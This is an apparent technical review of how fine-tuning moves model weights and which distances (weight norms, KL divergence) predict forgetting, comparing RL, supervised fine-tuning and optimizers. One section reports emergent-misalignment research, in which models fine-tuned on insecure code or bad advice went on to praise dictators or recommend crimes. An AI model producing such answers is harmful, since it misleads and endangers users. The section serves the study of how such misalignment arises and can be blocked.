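Bfloat16 values are closer together for smaller weights. Near 0.0001 the spacing is about 0.0000005, so a single step of the same size changes the stored value. In general, a step is guaranteed to change the value only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size.

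Miahi and Belilovsky measured this effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained by RL for 400 steps. About 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, although about 99% of the gradients were nonzero. After eight steps, more than 98% of the weights were still identical. Their explanation applies to Adam and similar optimizers, and plain gradient descent may behave differently. These per-step percentages are also a poor guide to the share of weights that change over a whole run, because many small steps can add up.

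Two experiments support the explanation. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that storing the weights in 32 bits removes most of it without improving task performance.

### Why counts of changed weights mislead

A count of changed weights depends on the number format. Suppose all the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model start at 0.010010, and training raises each of them by 0.00003. The L2 distance between the higher-precision master copies is about 2.5, but every bfloat16 weight is unchanged. Raising each weight by another 0.000003 would change all the bfloat16 weights.

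Rounding also distorts distances measured on released checkpoints, since a 16-bit file leaves out changes in the master copy that are too small to reach the rounding threshold. In the example, after the eleventh step, a true movement of 0.000033 appears as 0.000061. The rounded weights are therefore a poor record of how far the optimizer moved, but they are the right ones to use when relating movement to behavior because they produce the model's outputs.

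The rule for what counts as a change also matters. Zhu and colleagues criticize Mukherjee and colleagues for using one absolute tolerance for all weights. With a tolerance of 0.00001, for instance, a weight of 0.0001 could change by 9% and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead use a relative tolerance of 0.1%, which is smaller than the relative gap between any two bfloat16 values, so it detects every stored change.

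They argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because a master copy would let any consistent movement accumulate until it became visible. They also compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one block of the network, the sets of weights changed by two runs overlapped by 0.55 to 0.60 (the number both changed divided by the number either changed), compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along rows or columns of the matrices.

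Zhu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the pretrained model, which they think steers RL away from the directions that contribute most to its weight matrices. Rounding could also explain some of the overlap. All five runs began with the same small weights, and a small update is more likely to survive rounding when the weight is small, so equal updates to every weight would still change similar sets of weights.

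### Distances under supervised fine-tuning and RL

L2 distance avoids the arbitrary distinction between changed and unchanged weights. Yuan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with RL over one pass through the training data and found that supervised fine-tuning moved the weights much farther in every layer. Even so, the supervised model was less accurate in their pruning experiment.

RL may move weights less than supervised fine-tuning partly because its gradients are noisier, which makes Adam's steps partly cancel. The usual learning rates widen the gap. Miahi and Belilovsky note that RL is sensitive to large updates and typically uses lower rates than supervised fine-tuning. In their experiments, rates above about 0.000005 made RL training unstable.

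Yuan and colleagues suggest that larger supervised updates overwrite what a model learned through RL. During supervised fine-tuning, their method therefore freezes the weights that RL changed most and trains only on the tokens the model is most uncertain about.

### Emergent misalignment

Weight distances give little indication of how far a change in behavior will spread. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an aligned language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same kind of code as material for a security course.

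The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found them in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance, as Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The spillover bound of Awasthi and colleagues may explain such broad effects, but Nadaf looked for a more specific explanation inside a model.

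Nadaf studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, including three misaligned versions that Turner and colleagues had made by training low-rank adapters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Such adapters can be much smaller than the matrices they change. A rank-one adapter for a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has 10,240 trainable numbers, while the matrix has 26 million entries.

Nadaf first gave the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning, identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded the differences in its activations. For each of four subject areas, four directions captured the main differences, and these directions overlapped strongly across subjects. Nadaf calls the shared set a persona subspace.

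### The direction of the first update

Nadaf then asked whether fine-tuning on insecure code pushes the weights toward broad misalignment from the start. For a set of unrelated questions, the study subtracted the log-probability of an aligned answer from that of a misaligned one. The gradient of this difference gives the direction in weight space that most favors the misaligned answer. Adam's first step is approximately the negative sign of the fine-tuning gradient, so Nadaf measured how well the direction of that step agrees with the misaligned direction.

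The first fine-tuning step on insecure code favored misaligned answers more than the first step on the same code in an educational setting. The difference was positive for 69% of 75 groups of questions, but it was only about 7% of the effect that both datasets shared. A first step on harmless chat was closer to the misaligned direction than one on insecure code, with a cosine similarity of 0.0233 compared with 0.0192. Both values are far above the 0.0000029 for a random direction.

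These measurements predicted which questions would show the largest movement after as many as 375 training steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. Most of the correlation came from differences between questions that held for both datasets. When the models answered freely, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The small difference in the first step therefore didn't produce the expected difference in behavior.

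The complete weight changes of Turner and colleagues' three misaligned models agreed with the misaligned direction only one-fifth to one-seventh as much as the first training step on insecure code did, and less than the first step on harmless chat did. A direction that looks harmful at the pretrained weights therefore poorly predicts which finished models will be harmful.

Nadaf found stronger evidence by removing the persona subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona subspace to the original model's activations produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But restricting the weight gradients in the corresponding way left the rate of misaligned answers almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. A plausible reason is that many different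 weight changes can produce the same activations, so blocking some weight directions leaves others available.

Nadaf also measured the curvature of the loss along eight weight directions that summarize how the three misaligned models changed. None of these directions was flat, and their total curvature was 6.9 times that of eight random directions. On average, a movement along them needs to be only about 38% as long as a random one to change the measured loss by the same amount. All these results come from a single model. Removing the persona subspace also prevented the model from learning its narrow task.

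### Reasoning with 13 trained numbers

An even smaller adapter can change a model's performance. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With RL, training 13 parameters raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. With supervised fine-tuning, training 13 and 120 parameters raised it to 83% and 84%.

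Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix. It keeps the two strongest singular directions on each side, in $U$ and $V$, with their strengths in $\Sigma$, and adds

$$\Delta W=U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_iP_i\Big)V^\top.$$

The $P_i$ are fixed random two-by-two matrices, and training changes only the numbers $v_i$. Many weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, so a few numbers can adjust the whole network.

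Morris and colleagues suggest that RL needs fewer parameters than supervised fine-tuning because a correct-or-incorrect reward provides at most one bit per answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to reproduce irrelevant details of the examples. They also suggest that the model already knew the necessary mathematics and mainly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

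The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a second set of results, which takes its baseline from other work, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 91.8% after training 13 numbers, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. However, training 13 numbers raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from training every weight.

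Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, and barely improved when fewer than five parameters were trained. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

### Few trained parameters and long distances

Thirteen numbers occupy 26 bytes in bfloat16. This limits how many different models training can produce, but not how far those models can be from the base model. Doubling every $v_i$ doubles the change to every matrix without adding a parameter. Morris and colleagues report no norm for the weight change, so their result isn't evidence of a small parameter distance.

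The distance could even be large. Suppose a matrix's two greatest singular values are 30 and 20, and TinyLoRA's trained two-by-two matrix is 0.1 times the identity. The change has a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}\approx3.6$. By comparison, the norm averaged 0.0735 per matrix when Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen3-4B by RL with AdamW. TinyLoRA's change is also generally dense, so before rounding it can alter nearly every weight in the matrices it adapts.

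### What checkpoints leave unexplained

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows how much its weights changed in total, but not which of those changes altered its behavior. DARE's success shows that many different subsets of the weight changes can support the same performance, so the weights that moved farthest are not necessarily the ones that altered the behavior.

Released checkpoints also differ in several ways at once. The RL and supervised versions of Qwen3-14B in Zhu and colleagues' comparison started from the same weights, but the difference in how many weights stayed unchanged could come from the learning rate, the number of steps or the training answers as well as the method. Yuan and colleagues controlled more of these factors in their pruning experiments, but switching from RL to supervised fine-tuning still changes both the source of the answers and the distance the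 weights move, so the comparison can't establish that the longer distance causes forgetting.

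## Which distance predicts forgetting

Finding out which distance predicts forgetting requires many versions of one model, fine-tuned in different ways and all tested on a task the model learned before fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues made about 2,500 such versions of a small image classifier. The KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting far better than any measure of weight change. Later tests on language models only partly support this result.

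### A task with many right answers

The classifier has about half a million weights and ten possible outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, with an extra input that marks which kind each image is. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and counted any loss of accuracy on clothing as forgetting.

The digit task, ParityMNIST, tests only whether the network can tell even digits from odd ones. The network outputs one of the ten digit labels, and any label of the right parity counts as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. Language tasks also allow many correct outputs. For example, many different texts can solve the same math problem.

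Two models can therefore be equally accurate but at very different distances from the base model. Suppose the base model gives each even label a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04 for that picture, so it is right 80% of the time. One fine-tuned model gives each even label 0.198 and each odd label 0.002. Another gives the label 0 a probability of 0.982 and every other label 0.002. Both are right 99% of the time, but forward KL is 0.43 nats for the model that spreads its answers across the even labels and 3.11 nats for the one that nearly always answers 0.

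Supervised fine-tuning used arbitrary labels of the right parity. One version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another randomly labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any label of the right parity, using GRPO, an algorithm that scores each sampled answer against others for the same input. Learning rates ranged from 0.000003 to 0.001.

### How well each distance fits

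For each distance, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, L2 | 0.56 |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 |
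| Activations, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |

L2 distance between output probabilities, a behavioral measure closely related to function-space distance, predicted forgetting slightly less well than two of the weight measures. Forward KL may do better because, unlike L2 distance, it rises sharply when a model almost stops producing an answer that its base model often gave.

The low score for the Fisher-weighted distance is more surprising. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, so for small parameter changes the distance should approximate the KL on clothing images. The quadratic approximation is probably inaccurate for the larger changes in these runs.

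Two useful comparisons are missing. The table has no plain L2 or L-infinity distance between weights, the distances most closely related to early stopping under gradient descent and sign-like updates. It also has no KL measured on the clothing images themselves, which would show how much accuracy is lost by measuring on the new task instead. (The number of changed weights has no score, because the apparent sparsity came from bfloat16 rounding.)

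The reported uncertainty in each R², either 0.01 or 0.02, also applies only to this network and pair of tasks. The settings allow about 60 distinct training runs per method, so most of the roughly 500 points for each method are additional checkpoints from the same runs.

### Choosing labels close to the base model

If low KL protects old skills, supervised fine-tuning should cause less forgetting when its labels are chosen to keep KL as small as possible. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with what they call an oracle distribution. For each image, they looked for the always-correct distribution closest to the base model's and drew training labels from it. In the example above, that distribution gives each even label a probability of 0.2.

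Supervised fine-tuning on these labels preserved more accuracy on clothing than RL did. A model trained instead on labels generated by an RL-trained model matched the RL model on both tasks. Models trained on the two arbitrary labelings also fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL, although they traded off learning and forgetting differently. In this setting, the learned distribution mattered more than the training algorithm.

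This is stronger evidence than the table, because the experimenters chose the labels and then observed the forgetting. But labels that require less change in the outputs may also move the weights and activations less, so the experiment doesn't isolate KL from the other distances. It also doesn't favor forward KL over reverse KL. Forward KL is infinite for a model that never gives a wrong label its base sometimes gave. If we allow a tiny error rate to avoid this, both directions select the same distribution as that rate approaches zero.

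### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Let $S$ be the set of correct answers to a prompt and $\pi_0(S)$ the probability that the base model gives one of them. For any distribution $q$ that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\ln\pi_0(S).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the value is smallest when the first term on the right is zero. This happens when $q$ is the distribution of the base model's own answers with the wrong ones discarded. If the base model is right 80% of the time, a model with perfect accuracy must be at least 0.22 nats away from it. If the base model is right 1% of the time, the minimum distance is 4.6 nats.

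RL with a right-or-wrong reward repeatedly samples answers and makes the correct ones more probable. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, this process converges to the policy closest to the base model in reverse KL, among those that are always correct. The proof assumes that the policies form an exponential family that includes an always-correct one, and that each step is fitted almost exactly. Neural networks generally don't meet these conditions. The theorem is also about reverse KL, while forward KL was the better predictor of forgetting.

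They tested the explanation by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods. GRPO and a simpler method that learns only from correct answers sampled answers from the model as it trained. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, which learns from pairs of correct and incorrect answers, used fixed answers from elsewhere. The two methods that sampled from the model reached the same accuracy as the other two with a much smaller KL, whether or not they used incorrect answers.

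Sampling from the model during training doesn't guarantee a small change when the new task is far from what the model already does. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) simulated learning with bell-shaped distributions and found that the RL version also began to forget as they moved the target farther away.

### From the new task to the old one

One possible reason that KL on pictures of digits predicts accuracy on pictures of clothing is that both tasks use the same weights. In the spillover bound of Awasthi and colleagues, the change in a model's outputs on other inputs depends on how much fine-tuning has to change its outputs on the training examples and on how strongly the two sets of inputs overlap in the weights they use. If the base model and new task stay the same, the overlap may vary little between runs, and forgetting would then follow the size of the change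 on the new task. A different task could change the overlap, and therefore the curve relating forgetting to KL. The bound covers only small changes under squared loss, so this is at best a partial explanation.

In ParityMNIST, high KL and forgetting may also be linked because the two image tasks share the same ten outputs. Training with only the labels 0 and 1 suppresses the other eight outputs, which the network also needs to classify clothing. Forward KL is especially sensitive to this kind of suppression. The network could use the extra input to confine the change to digits, but the training loss doesn't require this. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test how much of the forgetting arose this way.

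The paper offers some evidence on how training on one task causes forgetting on the other. Training steps that changed the KL on digits more also tended to point more directly toward higher loss on clothing. A second test took language models with similar accuracy on the new task and compared their activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means the relationships between neighboring passages are unchanged, RL models scored 0.94 and supervised models 0.56. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore changed how the model represented text unrelated to its training. The paper leaves the mechanism open but names interference between representations and limited capacity as candidates.

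### The weaker fit in language models

The same quadratic fit gave an R² of 0.71 for the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the residuals average zero. The zero average is weak support for their explanation, because the residuals of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero. Something other than KL could also affect forgetting and produce the same scatter.

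Chen and colleagues tested the relationship on other tasks, as did Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* compared KL with the preservation of a model's internal circuits. The three studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| Study | Base models | New task | KL measured | Fine-tuned models |
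|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles | Forward, on 100 evaluation examples | 18 in total |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Learning from synthetic news or biomedical documents | Per token, on the training data, direction not stated | 6 for each base model and dataset |
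| *Mechanistic origins* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Science questions | Forward, on the old tasks | One supervised, one RL |

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and the average loss of accuracy on other tasks. Squaring it gives 0.27, much less than the 0.71 from the quadratic fit, although a linear correlation isn't strictly comparable with a quadratic fit.

Much of the correlation's weakness comes from combining three tasks with very different KL values. The Llama model trained by RL on arithmetic puzzles had a KL of 70.6 and lost no accuracy elsewhere, while the one trained on instruction following with supervised answers had a lower KL of 61.1 and lost 26.2 percentage points. Within each task, the published values give correlations of 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both general knowledge and arithmetic, though each is based on only six models.

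Even these correlations mostly reflect the gap between RL and supervised fine-tuning. For each base model and task, Chen and colleagues trained one supervised model on answers from a larger Llama model and another on the base model's own correct answers. In four of the six pairs, the model with the larger KL forgot less. KL separated RL from supervised fine-tuning well but poorly predicted which supervised model would forget more.

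Training data that resemble the base model's output don't guarantee a small KL after training. The Llama model trained on the base model's own correct answers in general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, and its KL was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after RL. This training should have worked like the oracle labels, since discarding wrong answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to the base. Two passes over at most five sampled answers per question may have made the model much too certain of those particular answers.

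### Negative correlations and a reversed ranking

Padmanabhan and colleagues studied a different kind of fine-tuning, in which a model must absorb facts from documents. They compared KL with forgetting on instruction following and mathematics:

| Base model | Documents | Correlation, instruction following | Correlation, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | News | 0.22 | 0.54 |
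| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | News | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and none of these correlations does. They therefore don't establish that a larger KL reduces forgetting, though they do count against a strong relationship that holds everywhere. If the relationship is linear, an R² of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84. If that were the true correlation, six independent runs would give −0.55 or lower only about once in a thousand.

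Training on the biomedical documents also left less forgetting to predict. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news lowered the Llama model's instruction-following score by 17 points, while fine-tuning on the biomedical documents did not lower it. A model also can't learn that a fact has changed without changing its predictions on text that states the fact, so some of the KL on the training documents may measure successful learning.

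*Mechanistic origins* reports a reversed ranking, in which the RL model had a larger KL from the base than the supervised model but retained more of its earlier ability. The RL model also preserved more of the base model's circuit, the set of attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that contributed most to the base model's answers. Its circuit included about 68% of those heads, compared with 52% for the supervised model's.

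The paper states the KL comparison without giving values for KL or accuracy on the old tasks, so a reader can't judge how large the reversal was. According to the method section, RL began from the supervised model, so its KL includes the effects of both stages of training, but the results describe both runs as starting with the base circuit intact. The researchers also used chemistry questions to identify the circuits, so the overlap doesn't directly show what happened to the circuits behind older skills.

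This comparison uses KL on the old tasks, so it doesn't directly test the claim in *RL's Razor*, which is about KL on the new task. Still, KL on the old tasks apparently put the two models in the wrong order here, even though one might expect it to predict forgetting better than KL on the new task. That can happen when a model changes its wording without changing whether its answers are right.

### What a correlation across runs can establish

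The choice of runs can make the same relationship look strong or weak. Shenfeld and colleagues combined RL with deliberately unusual supervised labels and varied the learning rate more than 300-fold. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared six models per setting, none of them trained by RL. When models are similar, there is little variation to correlate, so errors in the benchmark scores matter more. Chen and colleagues also trained their RL models with an explicit KL penalty, which Shenfeld and colleagues did not use in their main experiments.

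When results from several tasks are combined, the correlation between KL and forgetting partly reflects differences between the tasks. The minimum KL depends on how often the base model already answers correctly, and KL summed over a long answer is usually larger than over a short one. A curve fitted to one base model and task can help a developer rank further runs of the same kind, but not choose a safe KL for another task.

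A high correlation doesn't show that KL causes forgetting. More training steps or a higher learning rate can increase both, even if neither affects the other. This can't fully explain the ParityMNIST table, since L1 weight distance should also grow with more training, and its R² was only 0.34. To show that KL itself matters, an experiment would have to change KL while holding other plausible causes fixed, such as how far the weights and activations move.

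### More data, less drift at first

*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that KL from the base model first fell and then rose as the amount of fine-tuning data increased. More training therefore does not always move a model farther from its base. The study fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to answer factual questions, using training sets of 60 to nearly 30,000 examples, and measured KL on facts that the base model already completed correctly more than 75% of the time.

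The KL decreased between 60 and 240 examples and later increased, most sharply when the base model barely knew the training facts. Accuracy on the well-known facts declined as the KL grew. After training on 1,920 examples, that accuracy was 93.2% if the base model already knew the training facts well and 83.5% if it had never completed them correctly.

Each run made one pass through its data in batches of eight, so 60 examples gave about 8 steps, 240 gave 30 and 1,920 gave 240. The 8-step run therefore had a larger measured drift than the 30-step run. Ye and colleagues attribute this to unstable training on too little data. However, each dataset size had a separate run with its own complete learning-rate schedule, so stopping the longest run after 8 steps might give a different result.

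This study also uses an unusual KL, a reverse KL computed only on the first token of the answer and only over the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model ranks highest, with both models' probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Ye and colleagues chose this so that common words such as "the" wouldn't dominate the comparison, but it can hide real changes. Suppose the base model starts its answer with "the" 60% of the time, "Paris" 30% and "Lyon" 10%. If fine-tuning nearly eliminates "the" and "Paris" is still three times as likely as "Lyon", the full reverse KL is about 0.92 nats, but a KL restricted to the two cities is zero. The set of ten tokens can also change from run to run, which could affect the shape of the curve.

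### Small weight changes as evidence of less forgetting

Ye and colleagues also took the weights that training had changed most and restored their pretrained values. For the model trained on 1,920 unfamiliar facts, restoring 20% of the weights undid about 92% of the total weight change. Accuracy on related questions rose from 45.0% to 54.8%, so many of the largest changes had apparently lowered it.

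But accuracy didn't keep improving as the weights moved closer to the base:

| Weights restored | Total change undone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| 20% | 92.1% | 54.8% |
| 40% | 96.3% | 55.4% |
| 60% | 98.7% | 1.5% |

Of the four models, the last has weights closest to the base, but it answers almost no questions correctly. This may be partly because it lost the question-and-answer format learned in fine-tuning. Even so, a smaller parameter distance didn't ensure that the model could still express what it had learned.

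This matters for explanations that attribute forgetting to large weight changes. *RAFT* (Li, Shi et al., 2026) argues that training on answers unlike a model's usual responses forces abrupt shifts in its weights, which overwrite earlier knowledge. Its method rewrites the answers to suit the model and adds a KL loss. On text generated by the model being trained, this loss pulls that model's predictions toward those of the original model, which is also shown the reference answer. Across three small language models and five subject areas, RAFT improved average accuracy in the new subject by 23.2% over ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and improved scores on two general benchmarks by 18.2% and 10.2%.

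A smaller L2 distance from the base model would fit this explanation, but it wouldn't show that moving the weights less preserved the model's general abilities. RAFT both changes the training answers and constrains the outputs, and either change could reduce both forgetting and weight movement. Li and colleagues criticize L2 penalties for not accounting for how the model behaves, and the same objection applies to L2 distance as evidence of retention. A more informative comparison would match RAFT and ordinary fine-tuning on accuracy in the new subject and on output KL, then check whether the model with the smaller L2 distance still forgot less.

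## Experiments that change only the optimizer

Two fine-tuning runs can start from the same weights and train on the same data, but use different optimizers, such as AdamW and Muon. The optimizers' updates have different shapes, so one run can end up farther from the base model than the other in one norm and closer in another. Comparing how much the two models forget then tests which distance tracks the change in behavior. No parameter distance tested this way has always ranked runs correctly by how much they forget. Forward KL does slightly better, but it also ranks some runs wrongly.

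Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, work out a simple case in which a linear model learns one new example. Let $z$ be the example's input, and suppose the output must rise by 1. Sign descent, a stand-in for Adam, converges to the weight change $\mathrm{sign}(z)/\|z\|_1$, while Muon without momentum converges to $z/\|z\|_2^2$. For $z=(1, 0.1)$, the results are:

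| Optimizer | Weight change | L2 length | Output change on old input (0, 1) | Output change on old input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | (0.91, 0.91) | 1.29 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Muon | (0.99, 0.10) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

Both optimizers fit the new example exactly. Muon's shorter update changes the model's output less on the old input (0, 1) but more on (1, −1), so we can't tell from the L2 distance alone which optimizer forgets less.

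In real experiments, the two runs rarely learn the same amount. Each optimizer has its own best learning rate, and a higher rate usually increases forgetting. Researchers may compare optimizers at the same learning rate, at each one's best rate, or at equal performance on the new task, and this choice can change the result.

### Muon and AdamW in reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues trained four models by RL on 35,000 math problems, with three runs per optimizer. Two were Qwen3 models, and the other two were their own 1.2-billion-parameter models, one trained only with AdamW before RL and the other mainly with Muon. They used the best learning rate for math with each optimizer, and the models reached similar accuracy on math tests with either one.

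To describe the shape of the weight changes, they used stable rank:

$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_{op}^2}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $\Delta W$ and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. A change along one singular direction has a stable rank of 1, and a change spread equally over 100 directions has a stable rank of 100. Singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 12/9, or about 1.3, because one direction dominates.

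The table gives averages over weight matrices and the change in average score on six benchmarks unrelated to the math training:

| Model before RL | RL optimizer | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Stable rank | Benchmark change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B, AdamW-trained | AdamW | 0.070 | 0.0195 | 13 | +0.04 |
| | Muon | 0.116 | 0.0060 | 359 | +0.35 |
| 1.2B, Muon-trained | AdamW | 0.151 | 0.0657 | 5 | −0.34 |
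| | Muon | 0.511 | 0.0235 | 450 | −0.99 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AdamW | 0.058 | 0.0149 | 17 | +0.70 |
| | Muon | 0.213 | 0.0092 | 515 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | AdamW | 0.074 | 0.0174 | 19 | +0.37 |
| | Muon | 0.218 | 0.0083 | 656 | +0.35 |

Muon always produced the larger Frobenius norm and the smaller spectral norm of the parameter change. If we assume that a larger distance means more forgetting, the Frobenius norm correctly predicts the better optimizer for three of the four models, and the spectral norm for only one. Forward KL from the model before RL, measured on held-out math prompts, correctly predicts the better optimizer for all four.

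This is weak evidence for KL. Random guessing would get all four right one time in 16, and the gap for Qwen3-4B is only 0.02 points. Most of the differences are within the variation between runs. The Qwen3 models also improved on the benchmarks on average, so there was no net forgetting for KL to predict. The experiment does show that weight changes with very different shapes can have similar effects on old tasks.

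The ranking by KL also depends on the learning rate. At the same rate, AdamW generally produced a larger KL than Muon. But Muon's best rate was two to four times AdamW's, and when each optimizer used its best rate, Muon produced the larger KL in both Qwen3 models. AdamW's steps were only 1.1 to 1.4 times as large as Muon's at equal learning rates, so step size alone doesn't account for the difference in best rates.

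### Where forward KL ranks forgetting poorly

Forgetting can be measured by the loss on held-out pretraining text as well as by benchmarks. On the AdamW-trained 1.2-billion-parameter model, Muon had a lower KL than AdamW but raised this loss more, by 0.0124 compared with 0.0082. Zhao and colleagues found that, at a given KL, models forgot modestly less pretraining text when RL used the same optimizer as pretraining.

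The Frobenius norm does better on this measure, ranking all four combinations of 1.2-billion-parameter model and RL optimizer correctly by loss increase. But the relationship is far from proportional. On the Muon-trained model, RL with Muon produced a Frobenius norm 3.4 times as large as RL with AdamW did, but a loss increase only 6% larger. The learning rates follow almost the same order, so the ranking may partly reflect how aggressively each model was trained.

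The learning-rate sweeps also gave mixed results. In the 1.2-billion-parameter models, larger KL generally accompanied larger increases in loss, but its relationship with benchmark scores was inconsistent. In the Qwen3 models, larger KL generally accompanied worse benchmark scores but had no consistent relationship with loss on general text or chat. Qwen's pretraining data is unknown, so the researchers substituted text from their own datasets, and loss on that text may be a poor measure of what the models forgot.

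They conclude that forward KL is more informative about forgetting than learning rate or the size of the weight change. They base this mainly on plots and comparisons between optimizers, without fitting each distance to forgetting as Shenfeld and colleagues did for the image classifier.

### Supervised fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer

In supervised fine-tuning, the choice of optimizer seems to affect forgetting more. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained GPT-2-small once with AdamW and once with Muon, then fine-tuned both versions on math, instructions and code. For each optimizer, they tried several learning rates, evaluated checkpoints during training, and plotted the best combinations of loss on the new task and loss on pretraining text.

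Fine-tuning with the same optimizer used in pretraining always led to the least forgetting for a given amount of learning. Liu and colleagues call this optimizer-model consistency. They also found this advantage for AdamW over Muon when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on math, but they had no Muon-pretrained model of similar size to test whether Muon would do better there.

Their GPT-2 experiments also included plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more than AdamW or Muon for the same amount of learning. Gradient descent resembles an L2 penalty when stopped early, and SGD is the closest of the three optimizers to gradient descent. But the comparison included checkpoints from partway through training, so stopping early did not remove SGD's disadvantage.

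To explain the advantage of matching optimizers, Liu and colleagues approximate the forgetting caused by a change in one layer as

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\|\Delta W x\|_2^2,$$

where $x$ is the layer's input when the model reads pretraining text. Forgetting then depends on the activations that pretraining produced as well as on the size of $\Delta W$. They found that AdamW produced sparser activations than Muon, with more of each vector's length concentrated in a few entries.

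Sparse activations limit the harm from sign-like updates. Suppose a layer's input has 4,096 entries and an L2 length of 1, and no weight moves by more than $r$. If only one entry is nonzero, each output can change by at most $r$. If all the entries have the same size, an output can change by up to $64r$. Muon limits the spectral norm of the update, which gives the same bound for both inputs, so sparsity provides no similar protection.

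Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, fine-tuning with an optimizer from the same family as the pretraining optimizer gives a nearly optimal tradeoff. The proof treats the fine-tuning loss as linear and assumes that each pretraining optimizer shapes activations in a particular way. It also ignores constant factors, so optimizers that differ only by a constant factor could cause very different amounts of forgetting in practice.

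### An advantage mostly on one side

Zhao and colleagues also tested supervised fine-tuning, using 1.2-billion-parameter models pretrained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They varied the share of Muon steps from zero to 100% in both pretraining and fine-tuning, choosing at random between a Muon step and an AdamW step. The increases in pretraining loss for the pure optimizers, all at the same learning rate, were:

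| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Muon | 0.36 | 0.38 |

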